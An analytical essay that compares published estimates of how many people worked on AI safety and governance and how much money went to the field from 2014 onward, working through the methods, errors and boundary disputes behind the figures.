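The projection shows the field almost doubling in 2016 because it counts five groups founded that year at their full 2025 size. It adds another 110 people in 2021, including 40 at Anthropic, although McAleese's own estimate for Anthropic in 2022 had been 15. These jumps come from the founding dates and would appear even if the organisations had hired one person a year.

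This version fits Farquhar's figures much less well than the first one does. It gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2016 instead of 3 to 4, and OpenAI 15 instead of about 1.5. It also wrongly counts 15 people in Krueger's group from 2016. Krueger's position at Cambridge was new in 2021, according to Hogarth and Benaich. Moving the group to 2021 lowers the 2016 total to 93 and leaves the 2021 total unchanged.

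### Why the two models differ fourfold

A reader on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, asked why McAleese's new estimate for 2016 was more than 100 researchers when his earlier one was fewer than 50. McAleese gave two possible reasons: the new list had more organisations, and the new model held staff numbers constant. Applying each method to both lists could separate the two effects.

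| Method | List of organisations | 2016 | 2021 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from zero | 2022 | 25 | 137 | 40 per cent |
| Straight line from zero | 2025 | 25 | 86 | 28 per cent |
| Constant since founding | 2022 | 110 | 197 | 12 per cent |
| Constant since founding | 2025 | 108 | 264 | 20 per cent |

The 2016 estimate depends on the assumption about how organisations grew, and hardly at all on the choice of list. With either list, assuming straight-line growth gives 25 researchers and assuming constant staffing gives about 110.

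The same reader had noticed that McAleese always revised past years upwards. The reader argued that if McAleese kept discovering people who had been working on AI safety for years, the 2025 count might also be missing a lot of people, and the true number could be 50 to 100 per cent higher. The 2016 revision doesn't support this, since the longer list added nobody. For 2021, the change of method accounts for 60 of the extra 127 researchers and the new list for the other 67, so that revision may support the reader's argument.

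The lists also differ in ways that affect the 2021 estimates. The 2025 list has no row for Alignment Forum authors, who accounted for 37.5 people in the straight-line estimate. It adds groups that existed in 2021 but had no row in the 2022 list, such as the Stanford centre and Constellation. Several of these groups would count as AI safety under a broad definition but might not under a narrow one.

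Neither growth assumption suits every organisation. Constant staffing is wrong for any group that hired gradually, and it applies any change in the current headcount to earlier years too. For example, one commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people in 2025, and changing its row from 30 to 40 would also add ten researchers to 2016. The straight line reduces this problem, but McAleese pointed out that it would be inaccurate for a group that grew quickly and then stopped growing. The straight line is clearly better for 2016, because Farquhar's numbers from the time rule out anything near 110. The choice is less clear for 2021, because the straight line leaves the newest groups at zero, while constant staffing includes people they hired over the next four years.

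### Closures and errors in the rows

Both methods start from a list of organisations remembered in 2022 or 2025, so they can easily miss groups that had disappeared by then. The 2025 list has a column for closures, but its only three entries are from 2024: FHI, Bowman's group at New York University, and MIRI. MIRI stayed open, but appears from 2024 in McAleese's other list as an advocacy organisation. Removing the three organisations' 25 people reduces McAleese's total from 629 FTE to 604 active FTE.

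No group on the list closed before 2024. Other groups probably closed or dropped the subject in the previous 14 years, and Farquhar's spreadsheet contains a couple of dozen small university projects from 2016 that were due to end within a few years. Ought, one of the smaller groups that Hogarth and Benaich mentioned in 2021, is in neither of McAleese's lists, although AI Watch lists 29 people who had worked with it. Leaving out groups like these lowers the earlier totals more than the later ones, so growth looks faster than it was.

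The first version of the 2025 list mistakenly included Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. After a reader spotted the error, McAleese replaced the two rows on LessWrong with one of 30. The rows there now add up to the 629 he gives in the text, but the foot of the table still shows the old total of 645. The EA Forum version kept both entries, and its rows add up to 649. Since Apart Research dates from 2022, the error does not affect the estimates for 2016 to 2021.

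The entry for CHAI does affect them. McAleese gave the centre 10 FTE in 2025, down from 25 in his 2022 count. A member of CHAI called the 10 a major undercount and estimated 18. If staffing is assumed constant, using 18 would add eight people to every year from 2016 onwards. An error of that size would also suggest how far off the other guesses could be, because CHAI publishes a staff page and should be among the easier organisations to count.

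The CHAI member also made the broader objection that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, while many researchers, especially at universities, work on the subject without belonging to one. In the discussion on the EA Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese accepted this and called his total a proxy for the size of the field. He also said he had found organisations with web searches and Google's Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites himself.

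### Estimates since the recount

The figure of 400 still circulates, sometimes with the wrong date. A question posted on the EA Forum in March 2024, *What happened to the ‘only 400 people work in AI safety...’*, dated it to 2020, at least two years too early. McAleese replied by applying his 28 per cent growth rate to the 400 for a year and a half, which gave about 580 people. That rate covered only technical researchers, and he suspected the true number was much higher because university research had grown faster. His 2025 recount found 1,100 people, including non-technical staff, nearly double the 580.

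No recount for 2026 seems to have been published. In an undated comment on his newsletter, Todd wrote that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates but they had not come out. Based on knowing the organisations, he believed the number of people working on misalignment was in the "thousands rather than tens of thousands".

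## Counts of governance researchers

In his post for AI Impacts, Farquhar wrote that budgets for strategy, his word for most governance research, grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, while the field's total spending doubled. But his table shows strategy budgets growing by 61 per cent, from $0.93 million in 2015 to $1.50 million in 2016. The 20 per cent figure is closer to the 16 per cent growth in 2015, so he may have used the wrong year or kept a number from an earlier draft.

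In Farquhar's table, strategy's share of the field's spending fell from 46 per cent in 2014 to 28 per cent in 2015 and 23 per cent in 2016. He forecast that spending on strategy would grow by 43 per cent in 2017 and total spending by 39 per cent, so he didn't expect the share to keep falling.

He thought non-technical work had probably lagged because it was harder to say what training it needed, and he suggested setting up a master's or doctoral course. FHI and its strategy centre accounted for $1.2 million of the $1.50 million in budgets for non-technical work in 2016. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had also worked on AI strategy for some time but was much smaller. A few newer groups, including a team at Yale studying the global politics of AI, mostly paid their members little or nothing, so they add little to the budget total.

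At a guessed $100,000 per person, $1.50 million would pay for 15 people. That figure includes some FHI staff who worked on subjects other than AI and omits unpaid people at Yale and elsewhere.

### GovAI and CSET

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) took its name in 2018, when it was a group inside FHI. Its annual reports give the size of its core research team for three years.

| Year | Core researchers | Affiliates and collaborators |
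|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | No figure |
| 2019 | 7 | 16 |
| 2020 | 9 | 21 |

That is growth of 34 per cent a year, though it amounts to only four people. GovAI's 2018 report also mentions two project managers, who together made up 1.5 FTE. In 2019, GovAI received over 250 applications for a summer fellowship and took five people, so a lack of interested candidates can't have kept the team small. The 2021 report gives no staff total. GovAI spent much of that year leaving Oxford to become an independent non-profit, and raised $3.8 million for the years ahead.

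GovAI's report for 2020 lists at least seven affiliates who also worked at CSET, OpenAI or DeepMind. Counting GovAI as 30 people (9 researchers plus 21 affiliates and collaborators) and then adding the staff of the other three organisations would count those seven twice. Other affiliates had university posts and may have worked for GovAI a few days a year.

CSET was much larger. *CSET at Three* reports that CSET had two employees in December 2018 and 53 full-time staff three years later. The same page also gives the total number of people employed over that time, 95 staff and 78 students, which is easy to mistake for the headcount.

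It is much less clear how many of the 53 worked on AI safety in the sense used here. The research CSET highlights covers immigration rules for skilled workers, the American AI workforce and the supply of computer chips. CSET also ran a translation service for Chinese and Russian documents and started a biotechnology programme in August 2021.

Including even a small share of CSET would have changed the picture Farquhar described. Its founding grant came to $11 million a year if spread evenly, and a fifth of that, $2.2 million, is slightly more than he had forecast for the whole field's strategy work in 2017.

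### Which policy work counts?

Farquhar counted technical researchers by whether they saw their own work as AI safety, but this test is harder to apply to policy. For example, someone who writes a CSET paper on the machines that make advanced chips may care mainly about competition between the United States and China, but the same analysis would help a government that wanted to control who can build very powerful AI. A strict count would exclude this person, while a count based on how the work can be used would include them.

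Farquhar noted that many people from outside the AI safety community were moving into near-term AI policy. He left them out, but a looser count that included them would be much larger. CSET says in its *Annual Report 2025* that it quickly became the largest AI policy research organisation in the world. If all its staff counted, it would have more people than most of the other groups combined.

Institutes that cover several fields cause a similar problem. In 2020, AI was one of four research areas at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), alongside biological risks, the global environment and the management of extreme technological risks, according to the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*. CSER's AI researchers belong in the count, but its total staff number is a poor guide to how many there were.

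Counting authors instead of staff doesn't help much. A 2020 report on how AI developers could make their claims easier to verify had 59 authors, but only three were GovAI researchers and six were GovAI affiliates. Many of the other 50 presumably had main jobs outside AI governance.

### The count of 86 in 2022

Nobody seems to have published a field-wide count of governance researchers before 2022. Todd's figure of 430 people working on AI included governance staff but didn't separate them out.

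In a September 2022 post, McAleese estimated that there were 86 full-time non-technical researchers, with a range of 41 to 203. He was less confident in this estimate than in his count of technical researchers, because non-technical work is less clearly defined and he had spent less time on it.

| Organisation | Estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| GovAI | 10 | 5 | 15 |
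| OpenAI | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| DeepMind | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Rethink Priorities | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Open Philanthropy | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| FLI | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Epoch | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| CSER | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| AI Impacts | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 86 | 41 | 203 |

The range for the total has the same problem as the one in his technical table. It would be roughly 70 to 130 if the errors in the rows were independent, but anyone who is strict about who counts as a governance researcher at CSET would probably be strict about Cambridge too.

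For the "Other" row, McAleese looked at about 45 Google Scholar profiles with the tag "AI governance" and found eight people who didn't work at the organisations he had listed. This search would miss anyone without a profile and anyone who described the same work as international relations or law.

### From 93 to 55, and back to 86

The first version of the table had a total of 93. A reader argued in the comments that the true number was about 55. The reader went through the rows and cut the total to about 42, then added eight people at Rethink Priorities and perhaps five at Open Philanthropy, both of which McAleese had left out.

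Less than half of the cut came from correcting who was working on AI risk. McAleese had counted 10 researchers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and five at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but the reader thought neither had any full-time non-technical research staff. McAleese had also counted 10 each at Epoch and GoodAI. Epoch, which studies trends in AI, had about three FTE, and GoodAI, which did technical research, had at most a few people on governance. These corrections remove about 29 people and don't depend on how governance research is defined.

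The other 20 or so came from four organisations where the boundary mattered more. The table shows how the estimates for them changed, and it uses the reader's later comments where those gave more detail. McAleese's ranges are in brackets.

| Organisation | First version | Reader | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 10 | A few | 10 (5 to 40) |
| Leverhulme Centre | 10 (5 to 70) | About 3 | 4 (3 to 10) |
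| CSER | 5 (5 to 10) | About 3 | 3 (2 to 7) |
| FLI | 5 (5 to 20) | About 2 | 4 (3 to 6) |

Counting everyone on a staff page can give far too high a number, as at the Leverhulme Centre, also at Cambridge. McAleese found seven senior research fellows and 14 research fellows there, but many of them also worked elsewhere, so he lowered his estimate to five. The reader looked at the five people on the centre's most relevant page. One was already in the CSER count and another didn't seem to work on safety, which left three. McAleese settled on four, less than a fifth of the 21 fellows.

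McAleese counted five people working on AI policy and governance at FLI. The reader pointed out that the institute did mostly policy work and field-building, with only about two people listed as researchers. Both counts could be correct, since McAleese and the reader disagreed about what a researcher was.

McAleese kept his estimate of 10 for CSET. He had found a core of about five researchers there, 20 to 30 other people, and over 20 publications so far that year, only about half of which seemed to be about AI governance. The reader replied that, according to someone they trusted, CSET had well under 10 researchers focused on safety. Neither had a list of names. Ten would be about a fifth of the 53 full-time staff that CSET had reported, and three would be about a twentieth.

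McAleese accepted most of the corrections, but the total hardly fell because he also added people. His comments record enough of the changes to reconstruct them. He removed 40 people, including the 10 at GoodAI, which he moved to the technical table. That left 53, close to the reader's final figure. He then added Rethink Priorities, Open Philanthropy and the "Other" row, and raised OpenAI and DeepMind from five to 10 each, which brought the total to 86.

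The last of these additions is the weakest. A commenter said only that OpenAI had more than five non-technical researchers, and McAleese gave both companies a range of 1 to 20 and marked his confidence as low. The reader also thought "Other" should be about four. McAleese's table comes to 70 with the reader's figures for that row and the four disputed organisations, counting "a few" at CSET as three. That is probably a better estimate for 2022 than 55 or 86, because it keeps the groups that the reader hadn't considered and drops people whose connection to AI risk was doubtful.

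Hilton's second estimate, in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, gave similar numbers. Subtracting technical researchers from its totals leaves 151 governance researchers from AI Watch, 100 from Leech's method and 81 from McAleese's table. Combining the three gives 107, which is close to 86 partly because McAleese's count was one of the inputs.

### The 2025 list

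McAleese's 2025 recount put non-technical staff at 489, more than five times his 2022 figure. Of these, 253 were at 21 groups that already existed in 2021. That subtotal uses each group's 2025 staff, so it is not an estimate for 2021. For example, it includes 40 people at GovAI, whose core team was nine in 2020.

McAleese also broadened this list to include advocacy as well as research, and he added ten groups founded by 2021 that were not in his 2022 table. These groups have 107 people in total, including 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work on the effects of AI on society more generally. Farquhar, who excluded near-term policy work, would probably have left out most of those 30 people.

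McAleese's estimate for the Leverhulme Centre rose from four people to 25. Someone who worked there commented that the centre covered a very broad range of governance, ethics and humanities topics, and guessed that perhaps a quarter of the 25 worked on the governance of transformative AI. That would be about six people, an increase of about two rather than 21. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each organisation worked on AI safety and might sometimes have guessed too high.

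The same commenter expected the problem to affect other broad groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute. Correcting only the Leverhulme Centre's figure lowers the count from 253 to about 234. Also counting only a quarter of the staff at CSET, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI would lower it to 193, though nobody has suggested that a quarter is right for those four.

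The table applies McAleese's two back-projection methods to both lists to show how much the boundary affects the counts. It uses the founding years in the 2025 list and leaves out the "Other" row in the 2022 list, which has no founding year.

| Method | List of organisations | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from zero | 2022 | 10 | 58 |
| Straight line from zero | 2025 | 12 | 109 |
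| Constant since founding | 2022 | 39 | 72 |
| Constant since founding | 2025 | 84 | 253 |

The choice of list nearly doubles the straight-line estimate of governance researchers in 2021 and more than triples the constant one, though it made almost no difference for technical researchers in 2016. The ten added groups account for 107 of the 181 extra people in the constant estimate, and most of the rest come from higher figures for GovAI and the Leverhulme Centre.

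GovAI's own reports provide the only good check on the method. A straight line from zero in 2018 to 40 people in 2025 gives GovAI about six in 2019 and 11 in 2020, while it reported seven and nine. A line from zero in 2018 to the 10 people in the 2022 table gives only 2.5 and five. Both lines are wrong for 2018, because the group already had five full-time researchers when it took its new name that year.

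McAleese also cited the rise in Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, as evidence of growth. But people choose their own tags, and the phrase had become much more common by then, so the count could include lawyers who advise companies on complying with AI rules as well as researchers at GovAI.

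## University and company work missing from the totals

Many computer scientists work on making AI systems reliable without calling themselves AI safety researchers, and the counts of staff and grants leave out nearly all of them. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to estimate what the academics among them contribute in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). Hilton later used Leech's method as one of the three inputs to the figure of 400.

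Leech argued that some problems matter both to ordinary AI researchers and to people worried about AGI. One is robustness, which means that noise or hostile inputs can't easily break a system. Another is transparency, the ability to see what a trained system has learned and what it is aiming for. Transparency was central to 6 of 11 proposals for aligning AGI that another researcher had recently summarised. McAleese's summary of Leech's argument adds safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without doing damage while learning.

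### Leech's estimate, worked through

Leech started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then estimated what share of their work was relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety that also helps with long-term safety. Leech assumed that academic work was 80 per cent less effective than work aimed directly at AGI, so he counted a fifth of it.

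He invited readers to replace his values in the formula with their own. The formula is easier to use in the form SL × (C × CS + S), because the bracketed part is the share of AI research that bears on the safety of present systems. In *The state of global AI safety research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research data project at Georgetown University, later put safety at about 2 per cent of AI research. If a quarter of that helps with long-term safety, which is only a guess, the relevant share is 0.5 per cent. That gives 420 to 515 academics before the discount.

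| Discount on academic work | Equivalent number of AI safety researchers |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 378 to 464 |
| 80 per cent (Leech) | 84 to 103 |
| 98 per cent | 8 to 10 |

With Leech's discount, academia contributed about as much as the whole self-described field at the time. He found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew of 37 who worked full time.

The other two discounts come from a commenter who was unsure how much less useful research is when the researcher has never heard of existential risk. The commenter thought the loss might be only 10 per cent but wouldn't have been surprised by 98 per cent. The estimate is 45 times larger with the 10 per cent discount than with the 98 per cent one.

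Another commenter guessed that the self-described field did about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value. If that field had 100 people, academia's contribution would be equivalent to 43 more people, and the discount in this example would have to be about 90 per cent. The commenter reasoned that alignment probably needs focused attention, so people trying to do something else are unlikely to solve its core problems.

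Leech's examples partly support this objection. He listed nine academic contributions from the previous two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what someone wants from their behavior. But he rated two pieces of work that the self-described field had produced in 2019 alone as more significant. When the commenter pointed this out, Leech replied that the nine were just examples he had come across. He later wrote that his post's numbers were wrong but its argument was sound.

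Academia is so large that even a small share doing work relevant to AI safety amounts to a lot of people, but nobody has measured that share or how much to discount their work when counting it in the totals.

### McAleese's $1 million

In his funding overview, McAleese estimated that academic funding contributed between $220,000 and $64 million a year to AI safety. The lower figure covers only academics from the effective altruism movement, and the upper one includes all other academics. His best guess was about $1 million, which he called conservative. He was fairly sure that most of the university groups he knew of relied on money from Open Philanthropy and similar funders, and his chart already included those grants.

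He raised the figure to $11 million for 2023 because the National Science Foundation, an American government funder, had announced a new AI safety programme. That programme doesn't affect the totals for 2016 to 2021.

McAleese and Leech measured different things. Leech discounted academic work because he wanted to know how much it helped with AGI, but a university pays a researcher's full salary however much the work helps. At a guessed $100,000 each, the 420 to 515 academics in the example would cost $42 million to $52 million a year, close to the top of McAleese's range. McAleese's $1 million figure, which would pay for ten of them, counts only research explicitly about AI safety and so excludes most of the work that interested Leech.

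The choice could outweigh every other decision about the totals. Todd's components add up to $22.7 million for 2020 when counted by spending year. Adding $1 million barely changes that total, but adding $64 million raises it to $86.7 million, almost four times as much.

### Safety teams at companies

McAleese estimated companies' spending on their own safety researchers separately, for 2023:

company spending = safety researchers × median gross salary × 2

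He based the factor of two, his rule of thumb for overheads, on the tax returns of two non-profits. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times. Using MIRI's ratio would lower the result by 20 per cent, while using Redwood's would raise it by 65 per cent.

McAleese estimated a combined $32 million a year for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. His rule was to double the median salary to get the cost per employee, but he gave Anthropic's cost per employee as $600,000 when its median salary of $360,000 doubles to $720,000. Correcting this adds $3 million, assuming 25 safety researchers, the middle of his range for the company. He also thought the total was probably too low because companies spend much more on computing than non-profits do.

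The next table applies the formula to the 2021 count of fewer than 50 safety researchers at major labs. The results are illustrative because the salaries are from 2023. The table also includes Farquhar's older guess of $300,000 per researcher for comparison.

| Cost assumption | Cost per researcher | Cost of 50 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's guess | $300,000 | $15 million |
| McAleese's DeepMind salary, doubled | $400,000 | $20 million |
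| McAleese's OpenAI salary, doubled | $580,000 | $29 million |

The count was "fewer than 50", so the totals are upper limits for each cost assumption. With 40 researchers, they would be $12 million to $23 million. Spread over the years they covered, the five large Open Philanthropy grants came to $13.2 million in 2021, of which $11 million was for CSET. Companies may therefore have spent more on technical safety research that year than those five grants paid for.

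Adding spending on company safety teams to the grant totals for years before 2021 could count some money twice. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, for example, could have paid some of the company's safety salaries from 2017 to 2020.

The formula covers only people on safety teams. A commenter on Leech's post was helping to bring AI systems into hospital radiology clinics. The work included building extra models to catch unusual scans and check that each image showed the right part of the body. The commenter argued that every major company deploying machine learning had similar robustness problems and a commercial reason to solve them. No estimate of the AI safety field includes this work, and most of it never appears in a paper.

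### Counting papers

Publication counts provide a check on the totals that doesn't rely on payrolls or grants. The count closest to the self-described field is in Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. They included a paper only if the challenge of making such AI safe directly motivated it and it substantively addressed that challenge. They left out papers that would probably have been written without that motivation. Papers also had to be intended for other researchers, but didn't need peer review.

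One search aimed to cover everything that 17 organisations with an explicit interest in AI safety had produced since 2016 in traditional formats, such as journal articles, conference papers and preprints. It found about 360 items, including work on governance and forecasting. The number of technical papers it found fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020.

Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall in papers in 2020. Governance papers didn't fall, which counts against the obvious explanation, the pandemic. Riedel and Deibel published the database in December 2020, before some organisations had listed that year's papers, so part of the fall may be due to missing data. Their dating rule tends to raise the 2020 count, because it moves a 2018 preprint to 2020 if a journal publishes it then.

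With papers from outside the 17 organisations included, the total fell much less, from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020. Subtracting the 17 organisations' papers from these totals leaves 19 outside papers in 2019 and 32 in 2020. The outside share rose from 21 to 39 per cent, even though the compilers had no systematic way to find these papers. Blog posts also increased, but the compilers covered them haphazardly.

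ETO used a far broader definition. Its *How we define AI safety tools* describes safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. The definition includes robustness, explainability, bias, testing and alignment with human values, whatever the researcher's motive. It usually excludes privacy-preserving methods, purely theoretical ethics and research agendas. Policy papers are also less likely to qualify.

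CSET staff labelled a sample of papers by hand. ETO then wrote rules based on keywords and other clues, kept those that were right about at least 74 per cent of the papers they flagged, and used them to train a classifier, which sorted all the English-language AI papers in ETO's collection. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* warns that the classifier sometimes produces false positives.

ETO found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and yearly output grew by 315 per cent. AI research as a whole grew by 121 per cent over the same period, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so safety's share nearly doubled. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* puts the yearly count at about 1,800 at the start and over 7,000 at the end. If output had risen by the same number of articles each year, it would have averaged roughly 4,600 a year, but ETO's total works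 out at 5,000. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that much of the growth came early in the period rather than in a sudden jump in 2022.

A third count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), used a language model to classify papers by their titles and abstracts. It covered every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It defined AI safety more narrowly, putting fairness, explainability and general reliability in separate categories.

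| Count | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel, technical papers from 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | No figure |
| Riedel and Deibel, all technical papers found | 92 | 82 | No figure |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, three conferences | 9 | 26 | 31 |
| ETO, average for 2017 to 2022 | About 5,000 | About 5,000 | About 5,000 |

The number of conference papers on safety nearly tripled in 2020, when Riedel and Deibel found a fall. But the rise started from only nine papers, and safety's share of accepted papers stayed at 0.7 per cent in 2021. The conference count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much of the field published.

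Only five of the nine conference papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. The search probably missed about a tenth of these links, but a count of staff at safety organisations could still have left out the people who wrote several of the papers.

### The dispute over the boundary

The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) describes two groups that use the term "AI safety": safety engineers with long experience of checking real autonomous systems, and the newer community concerned with AGI. ETO's figures cover much of the first group's subject matter. The ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 in ETO's Research Almanac include Microsoft, IBM and the German engineering company Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

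The case for a narrow count is that it measures how many people are trying to reduce existential risk. Riedel and Deibel defended their test of motive as a practical choice, since far too many papers are relevant to safety. Without it, they would have had to include every paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), most of which are written for other reasons. The radiology commenter thought companies' robustness work deserved more credit, but also believed that over 90 per cent of explainability research was irrelevant to existential safety.

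Critics such as David Krueger, whose own research group appears in McAleese's lists, say that narrow counts leave out relevant researchers. Some work unconnected to existential risk may be more useful than work motivated by it, so on this view anyone counting researchers should judge the technical content of their work.

It is also hard to tell whether concern about safety motivated a paper, because academics rarely explain such motives in their papers. One of the database's two compilers called papers by Dan Hendrycks, a robustness researcher, "very borderline" because he might have written them even if nobody worried about transformative AI. The compiler added them but expected to drop them at the next review. In another discussion, an Open Philanthropy fellow who also worked on robustness said that safety had been the motive for about a dozen of their papers. Leech had met several academics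 who were interested in alignment but had never said so publicly.

Judging work by its content instead means deciding how useful each subject is, and opinions on that vary widely. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* rates one kind of robustness research 1 out of 10 for helpfulness and agent foundations, a MIRI speciality, only 3. Taken literally, these admittedly subjective scores imply discounting robustness work by two thirds relative to agent foundations, which is less than Leech's 80 per cent discount.

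Todd accepted Leech's main point but replied that the same problem affects most causes. For example, general biomedical research probably does more to slow ageing than the small amount of research aimed directly at it. In a passage quoted in the comments on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, 80,000 Hours says it usually counts only "direct effort" when scoring how neglected a problem is. It accounts for indirect help when scoring how solvable the problem is, reasoning that extra direct effort will make less difference where others are already doing most of the useful work.

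This defence of the narrow count is reasonable only if the second step happens. Readers who see only a figure of 50 or 300 researchers can't make that adjustment, and they may conclude that nobody else is doing anything useful.

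## How far the estimates disagree, and why

The highest estimate of the number of AI safety researchers in 2016 is more than eight times the lowest. Funding estimates differ less, and the first table lists the main ones.

| Year described | Year made | Source | What it covers | How it dates money | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2017 | Farquhar, AI Impacts | Whole field, including companies | Year of the work | $1.75 million |
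| 2015 | 2017 | Farquhar | The same | Year of the work | $3.28 million |
| 2016 | 2017 | Farquhar | The same | Year of the work | $6.56 million |
| 2016 | 2016 | 80,000 Hours | Research on risks from superintelligent machines | Not stated | "Well under" $10 million |
| 2017 | 2017 | Farquhar | Whole field, including companies | Year of the work (forecast) | $9.09 million |
| 2017 | 2017 | Open Philanthropy's records | Its grants to OpenAI and MIRI | Year of award | $33.75 million |
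| 2019 | 2020 | Todd, 80,000 Hours | Effective altruist donors only | Awards averaged over three years, plus guesses | $40 million |
| 2020 | 2020 | Ord | Work on AI risk | Not stated | $10 million to $50 million |
| 2020 | 2022 | *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* | Work on the worst risks from AI | Not stated | $50 million |
| 2017 to 2022 | 2025 | McAleese | Three large funds | Year of award | About $319 million in total |

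The two figures for 2016 are compatible. The figures for 2017 differ by a factor of 3.7. Those for 2020 differ by a factor of five, and that entire gap falls within Ord's own range. McAleese's total averages about $53 million a year, which is higher than Todd's figure, but it includes 2022.

The table of people includes Hogarth and Benaich's slide deck, State of AI (2021), and the revised count by Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*

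| Year described | Year made | Source | Who counts | Unit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 2017 | Farquhar, AI Impacts | Technical researchers at four groups | Headcount and FTE mixed | 12 to 13 |
| 2016 to 2021 | 2022 | McAleese, straight line | Technical researchers | FTE | 25 rising to 137 |
| 2016 to 2021 | 2025 | McAleese, constant staffing, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Technical researchers | FTE | 108 rising to 264 |
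| 2017 | 2022 | Todd, from memory | Technical researchers | Not stated | About 30 |
| 2018, often given as 2020 | 2018 | Vox, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* | Technical researchers | Full-time people | About 50 |
| 2019 | 2021 | Todd, 80,000 Hours | Highly engaged effective altruists in any role | Share of survey answers | 430 |
| 2020 | 2020 | Leech | The self-described field | Full-time people he knew of | 37 |
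| 2021 | 2021 | State of AI | Alignment researchers at seven organisations | Headcount | Fewer than 100 |
| 2022 | 2022 | Todd's Twitter thread | Technical researchers | Not stated | About 100 |
| 2022 | 2022 | *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* | Technical, governance and advocacy | People | 300 |
| 2022 | 2022 | McAleese | Technical and governance researchers | FTE | 363 |
| 2022 | 2022 | Hilton | Technical, governance and advocacy | FTE | 400 |

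McAleese's two back-projections also give figures for the years in between, so every year has at least two estimates.

| Year | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 12 to 13 (Farquhar) | 108 (constant staffing) | 8 to 9 |
| 2017 | 30 (Todd) | 110 (constant staffing) | 3.7 |
| 2018 | 50 (Vox) | 134 (constant staffing) | 2.7 |
| 2019 | 80 (straight line) | 430 (Todd) | 5.4 |
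| 2020 | 37 (Leech) | 154 (constant staffing) | 4.2 |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 (State of AI) | 264 (constant staffing) | More than 2.6 |
| 2022 | 100 (Todd's thread) | 400 (Hilton) | 4 |

Most of these gaps arise because the estimates differ in who they include, whether they count people or full-time equivalents, when they count money, and which sources they use.

### Who counts

Todd's estimate of 430 people for 2019 is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 50, which dates from December 2018 but is usually dated to 2020. The usual date would mean that the field lost 88 per cent of its members in a year, and even with the correct date the two figures imply implausibly fast growth.

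The two figures cover different groups. Todd's 430 covers highly engaged effective altruists who said in a survey that they worked on AI, whatever their job, while the Vox figure covers people who did technical research full time.

Hilton's later ratios can be used to roughly convert the estimate of 430 into one comparable with the Vox figure. Hilton estimated that 400 people worked directly on the problem in 2022 and about 800 had complementary roles, so one in three worked on it directly. Applying that ratio to 430 gives 143 direct workers. He thought about three quarters of direct workers did technical research, which leaves 107. That is still twice the Vox figure, but students and part-time researchers could easily account for the difference. The one-in-three ratio is the weakest part of this calculation, because Hilton's estimate of 800 was close to a guess.

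In 2022, a commenter on the announcement of *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* noticed the same mismatch, finding its estimate of 300 people surprisingly low after talking to so many effective altruists with an AI focus. Hilton replied that he was being strict and hadn't counted the time he spent writing the profile, or anyone else at 80,000 Hours. He put the number of engaged effective altruists at up to 10,000, which would make his 300 people about 3 per cent of them. In Todd's survey data, AI made up 18 per cent of the answers, although the respondents were a more committed group.

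Hilton also said that nearly all the people working to prevent an AI catastrophe were effective altruists. If he was right, Todd excluded few people by counting only those in the movement, and the gap comes mainly from how respondents understood "working on AI".

According to AI Watch's disclaimer, a listing mostly indicates that a position or organisation is associated with certain communities and claims to work on safety or alignment. AI Watch doesn't try to judge whose work makes AI safer. A broader description of the work can also raise the total a lot. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI, including the danger that a group could use AI to seize power. Some of the increase from 400 may be growth, but the two estimates describe the work too differently to tell how much.

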